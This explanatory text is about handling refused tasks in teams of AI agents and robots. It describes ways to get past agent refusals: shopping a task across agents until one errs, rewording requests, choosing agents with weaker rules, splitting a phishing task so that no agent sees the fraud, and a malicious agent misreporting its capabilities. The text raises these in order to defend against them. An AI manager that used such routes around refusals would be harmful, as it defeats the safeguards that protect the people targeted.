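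Even with a fixed list, a malicious agent could falsely report that it lacked a capability, and the planner would then give its work to another agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers got a subtask moved to the agent they wanted in 23 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent when they could write free text.

Kaer also withholds some useful information from the replacement. An agent that fails can report what it established and where it stopped, but only that agent sees the report, and only if it tries again. A new agent may therefore retry approaches that the first had already ruled out. For robots, a designer could avoid much of this loss by giving the reason fixed fields for the obstacle, the place, the time and the sensor. R2 would learn that R1's camera detected oil in aisle 4 at 10:02, and R1 would have no field in which to add instructions.

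### Second opinions

If the supervisor doubts R1's report of oil, it can reasonably have R2 check the aisle with a different sensor, because that would help establish whether there is oil.

A manager seeking a second opinion tells the second agent what the first objected to, and decides beforehand how to settle a disagreement. A manager that only wants an agent that won't object leaves out the refusal, rewords the request, or picks an agent because its rules are weaker.

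Persistence alone can produce a yes. Suppose every agent ought to refuse a request, but each accepts it by mistake one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent and the manager asks up to *n* agents until one accepts, the chance that it succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.9ⁿ
```

Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a task it should refuse, and the agents' mistakes are independent. If a manager passes the task along until one accepts, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 27 per cent with three agents and 65 per cent with ten. Asking three agents and following the majority would reduce it to 2.8 per cent. Copies of the same model give less protection, because their mistakes aren't independent.

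An objection on principle can also rest on a misunderstanding. An assistant might decline to write a phishing email that a company's security team wants for staff training. The manager should show that assistant the authorisation before trying another. If the assistant still declines, a person responsible for the training can decide whether another agent should write the email. Both that person and the second agent need to know about the refusal.

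Splitting a task can hide the reason to refuse it. For example, one agent might write a message that appears to come from a bank, while another collects addresses and a third sends the emails. Each may see too little to recognise the fraud. If someone has declined the whole task, each part should therefore include a record of that refusal.

### A procedure for reassigning tasks

The supervisor can combine these rules into a procedure that it follows after every refusal:

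1. Record the task, the worker, the time, the reason, and what would end the refusal.
2. If the reason applies to every worker, stop offering the task. Check the obstacle, remove it, or refer it to somebody with authority over it.
3. Otherwise, list the workers that the reason leaves open. Leave out those that have already declined this task, unless their reasons no longer hold.
4. Offer the task to the best worker on the list, with the record attached.
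5. If the worker accepts, stop offering the task to others. If it declines, return to step 1.
6. If the list is empty or the deadline has passed, find out whether nobody can do the task, nobody will, or nobody is free.

If a worker gives no reason, the supervisor has to weigh the possible reasons at step 2, and the conservative reading may rule out every other worker. After three refusals of the crate, the record might look like this:

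| Time | Worker | Reason | When to offer the crate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | R1 | Busy | At 10:20 |
| 10:01 | R2 | Faulty gripper | After a repair |
| 10:02 | R3 | Oil in aisle 4 | After somebody has cleaned the aisle |

The supervisor has to check every line for a task before repeating an offer. If it checked only R1's line, it would send R1 into the oil at 10:20.

If the supervisor offers each task to each worker at most once, it makes at most *n* × *m* offers for *n* workers and *m* tasks. With three robots and four tasks, the limit is 12. The supervisor usually makes fewer offers, because it stops offering a task once a robot accepts.

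Repeated offers remove this limit, so they need a deadline or a maximum number. A supervisor that offered every task to every robot every five minutes could make 144 offers in an hour. If it offered each task to each robot at most twice, it would stop after 24.

The record also helps robots avoid loops in a chain of hand-offs. Suppose R1 accepts the crate job and passes it to R2, R2 passes it to R3, and R3 passes it back to R1. Each robot has made only one offer, so none can detect the loop from its own records. If the record travels with the task, R3 can see that R1 and R2 have already had the job and return it to the supervisor instead. If no robot receives the task twice, three robots can pass it among themselves at most twice.

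MeshHeal's message doesn't list agents that only forwarded the task, so it avoids loops another way. Each agent estimates how many steps away the nearest agent with each ability is, and sends the task along the shortest route. While the task is heading for a particular ability, each step brings it closer, so it can't circle as long as the estimates are correct.

### Planning for refusals in advance

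A manager can also plan for refusals before it makes an offer. Replanning after each refusal takes time, and Wu and colleagues point out that the next plan may be no more acceptable than the last. Their planner for emergency responders therefore accounts for likely rejections from the start.

The planner keeps a count of each responder's rejections, without the reasons. When a responder rejects a plan, their count goes up by one, but the emergency stays the same in the model. All the counts return to zero once a plan goes ahead. With eight responders allowed three rejections each, the planner can face at most 24 rejected plans before the next one has to go ahead.

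Planning this way takes much more computation, because every situation in the emergency has a separate version for each combination of counts. Wu and colleagues put the number of combinations at 3⁸, or 6,561, for eight responders. If a count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the number should be 4⁸, or 65,536. An ordinary search can waste most of its computation on long hypothetical sequences of rejections in which nobody completes a task.

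Their planner first works out what to do if everybody accepts, then adds a response to each likely rejection. With 200 simulated futures per decision, this method scored 52.4 points more, out of 170, than an ordinary search of the same model. The ordinary search needed 10,000 simulations to reach a similar score. The method also took less time per decision than replanning after each rejection.

The planner needs a good model of who will reject what. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on earlier trials and updated it as people accepted and rejected plans. A supervisor that has seen only a few refusals would have a poorer model, and might do nearly as well by following the six steps instead.

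In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018) describe a planner that finds the points at which a robot might fail and selects in advance which robot would take over its tasks. It can then calculate the probability that the team completes its mission safely, including the reassignments. For example, if R1 has an 80 per cent chance of moving the crate and R2 would have a 70 per cent chance after R1 failed, the chance that one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94 per cent.

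In this model, a robot that fails can do no more tasks, but one that refuses a task can usually do others, so a designer would have to add a separate state for each kind of refusal. The calculation also depends on what caused the first failure. For example, if oil stopped R1, R2's chance of success is well below 70 per cent.

### Local repairs and central replanning

A central planner can reassign tasks, or the agents can do it among themselves. A planner with information about every robot can find a better allocation, but the robots may have to wait for it. In *GLocal*, Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues tested a combination in which robots first try to share out a broken robot's tasks and call the planner only if a task is left over.

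The robot that discovers the breakdown asks the others within range how willing they are to take each task. A robot without the right equipment answers −1. The others answer with 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance in metres from the task to the robot's position or to the nearest job it already has. A robot at a distance of 5 metres would answer 0.2 and one at 20 metres would answer 0.05, so the closer robot would get the task. A robot refuses only when it lacks the equipment, so the reason for a refusal is clear from the −1 itself.

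Frasheri and colleagues simulated ten robots with 50, 100 or 150 tasks and up to seven breakdowns, and repeated each combination 30 times. Central replanning gave the shortest missions when one or two robots failed. The mixed approach was best as failures increased, because the robots did not have to wait for a new plan after each one. It called the planner between 1 and 3.5 times on average, and needed more messages than central replanning but generally fewer than leaving everything to the robots.

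These were complete breakdowns rather than refusals, so the broken robot couldn't take a different task or report what was wrong. Sometimes a robot finished a task but broke down before telling anyone, and another robot repeated it. A worker that declines a job partway through should therefore report what it has finished as well as its reason for declining.

The negotiation also reached only robots within 100 metres. If a local search finds no taker, nobody nearby can help, but the planner may still find a robot farther away. The supervisor should likewise check how many robots received an offer before concluding that none can do the job.

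da Silva, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents*, divide the work by type of problem instead. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, a design in which an agent keeps track of what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Their robots handle known problems themselves, for instance by recharging a low battery. A central coordinator handles the rest by making a new plan or sending a different team.

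The researchers simulated a hospital in which two robots inspect rooms and two others disinfect them. They varied how often problems occurred and ran the simulation 30 times at each setting.

| Robots fix known problems | Coordinator replans | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No | Under 40% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% |
| Yes | Yes | Most, but under 80% |

Replanning accounts for most of the missions completed. When the robots could also fix known problems themselves, they called the planner less often and the missions were shorter, but slightly fewer missions succeeded. da Silva and colleagues attribute most of that drop to errors in the simulation. The results therefore support using local repairs to save time, but not to complete more missions.

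### Removing an agent and letting it return

In the cases so far, the worker has noticed that it can't do the task. MeshHeal deals with agents whose work gets worse while they continue to accept tasks and reply normally. Such an agent should decline but doesn't, so its neighbours have to detect the problem.

Other agents with the relevant ability review each result before anybody uses it, and replace it if it is poor. They also compare an agent's scores over time with those of its neighbours on similar work. If its scores stay well below theirs, the network stops giving it ordinary tasks, although it can still relay messages.

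Chen and colleagues tested this with six agents, two of which they secretly switched to a much weaker language model. MeshHeal answered 83.9 per cent of questions correctly after the switch and used about 51,000 tokens (units of text) per question. The best competing system scored 80.7 per cent and used 115,000.

In a longer test, the network excluded the two weak agents after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks. When the researchers restored the original model, the agents took another 46.0 and 45.0 tasks to return to normal work. An excluded agent becomes eligible for a trial task only once every ten tasks, and the network averages several scores before readmitting the agent.

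An occasional light lifting job could serve as R1's trial, in case its gripper has been repaired without anyone reporting it. More frequent trials would bring R1 back sooner, but would also produce more failures while the gripper was still faulty.

### When no worker is left

Eventually the supervisor may run out of workers for a task. Its next move depends on which of these situations it is in:

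| Situation | Example | Moves to consider first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can | The crate weighs 40 kilograms and each robot can lift 25 | Supply what is missing, split the task, relax the requirements |
| Nobody will | Every robot's rules forbid entering an aisle with people in it | Change what they object to, or ask a person with authority |
| Nobody is free | All three robots are busy until 10:20 | Wait, or interrupt a less important job |

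Smith's replies INELIGIBLE, LOW RANKING and BUSY roughly match these rows. The robots may also have different reasons for refusing, and then resolving one of them can be enough. If R1 is busy, R2 has a faulty gripper and R3 is too weak, the supervisor only has to wait for R1 to become free.

Some planners may assign a task even when no agent can do it. Lippi and colleagues require the planner to assign every task to exactly one agent, and they let designers represent inability as an extremely long completion time. If the only person who could do a task refuses it, the planner might still assign it to a robot that can't. Their minimum quality requirement may prevent this, but a manager should check explicitly that at least one capable agent remains. GLocal's simulation makes this check and ends the mission if a remaining task needs equipment that no working robot has.

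**Waiting** makes sense when a team is only busy and the job will still be worth doing later. Suppose the crate job loses 0.1 in value for every minute of delay, and interrupting R1's scanning would let it start 20 minutes sooner. The interruption saves 2 in value, so it is worthwhile if the scanning loses less than 2. In the simpler rule used by da Silva and colleagues, low-priority missions wait for a team, while a high-priority mission can cancel a low-priority one and take its robots. A cancelled mission restarts only if something triggers it, so a supervisor using this rule should put the interrupted job back on its list.

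**Supplying what is missing** might mean sending a procedure, replacing a gripper or granting a permission. When a Kaer agent lacks a capability, the suggested repair is to grant it before trying another agent. The user has to authorise any capability outside the set they approved for the task, so a planner can't resolve every refusal by giving agents more power.

**Splitting the task** helps when each worker can do part of it. Two robots that can each lift 25 kilograms might lift the 40-kilogram crate together if they can coordinate, or one robot could unpack it and move the contents in two trips. The supervisor needs agreement on every part before work begins. Otherwise, R1 might unpack the crate and leave its contents on the floor because no robot will carry them.

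**Relaxing the requirements** can mean changing the time or place as well as the conditions for bidding. The supervisor could accept delivery by noon instead of 10:30, or to a nearby shelf instead of the loading bay. It shouldn't relax a safety rule just because every robot has cited it. If all the robots refuse to enter an aisle with people in it, the supervisor can ask the people to leave so that a robot can enter without breaking the rule.

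The manager might also be able to do the task itself. A supervisor program can't lift a crate, but a language model that manages other models can often do their work. This is a good solution if the workers declined because they were busy or lacked a tool. If they declined because the task was harmful, the manager has the same reason to decline.

**Calling a person** is useful when the team lacks a physical ability or the authority to settle an objection. In the hospital simulation, when a room is too dirty to disinfect, the coordinator makes a new plan in which somebody cleans it first, and the robots then carry on. A person who is called needs the record of refusals, or they may start by sending R2 to the same aisle.

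If none of this works, the manager can drop the goal. It should do so before the remaining attempts use more resources than the task is worth, and it must tell every agent still working towards the goal.

### Telling the team that a goal is out of reach

The duty to tell the others is part of the theory of joint intentions, which describes what it means for agents to be committed to a goal as a team. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, use it to define messages such as requests and refusals. (This is Ira Smith, not the Reid Smith of the contract net.) Under the theory, what a team member has to do depends on what it believes about the goal:

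| What the agent believes | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| The team hasn't achieved the goal yet | Keep pursuing it |
| The team has achieved the goal | Make sure the whole team knows |
| The goal is impossible | Make sure the whole team knows |
| The reason for the goal no longer applies | Make sure the whole team knows |

An agent in any of the last three rows may stop pursuing the goal, but it hasn't met its obligations until the team shares its belief. Suppose all three robots are clearing aisle 4 and R1 finds that the crate is bolted to the floor. If R1 leaves without telling the others, R2 may go on clearing a path for a crate that nobody can move.

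R1 owes less if it declines before joining the team. In Smith and Cohen's account, the manager commits to treating the worker as a team member when it makes a request, but the worker has no commitment until it confirms. When the worker refuses, the manager learns that no team exists and is released from its obligations to that worker. If the manager still wants the task done, it can try other means. A worker may refuse for any reason, including a conflicting goal, which FIPA's formal definition doesn't allow.

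The definition is too strong for temporary refusals, though, because a worker that refuses is stating that it will never commit to the requested action. A robot that is busy until 10:20 should therefore make a counter-offer rather than refuse.

Even a sincere report may be wrong. R1 might mistake a jammed pallet for a bolted crate. If the other robots drop the goal as soon as R1 reports, one faulty sensor could end a job they could have finished. The supervisor should at least ask what R1 tried and, if the crate is important, send another robot to look.

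Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997) is a system for building teams of agents. It is based partly on joint intentions and adds a way to replace a member that can't do its part. The designer specifies how the team's goal depends on its members' roles, for example whether the team needs all of them or only one. If a member drops out, the others work out whether they can still achieve the goal without it. If the missing role is critical, they look for a capable member whose current role is less important. For example, if moving the crate takes one robot to lift and another to hold the door, R3 could leave its scanning and take over the lifting from R1. If nobody can fill a critical role, the team gives up the goal together.

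In Matteo Baldoni and colleagues' work on accountability in organisations of agents, an agent that takes on a goal also accepts that it may have to explain a failure. Another agent is responsible for using that explanation to deal with the problem. A notice that the crate can't be moved is enough to make R2 stop clearing the path, but a technician also needs to know that four bolts hold the crate to the floor and which spanner fits them.
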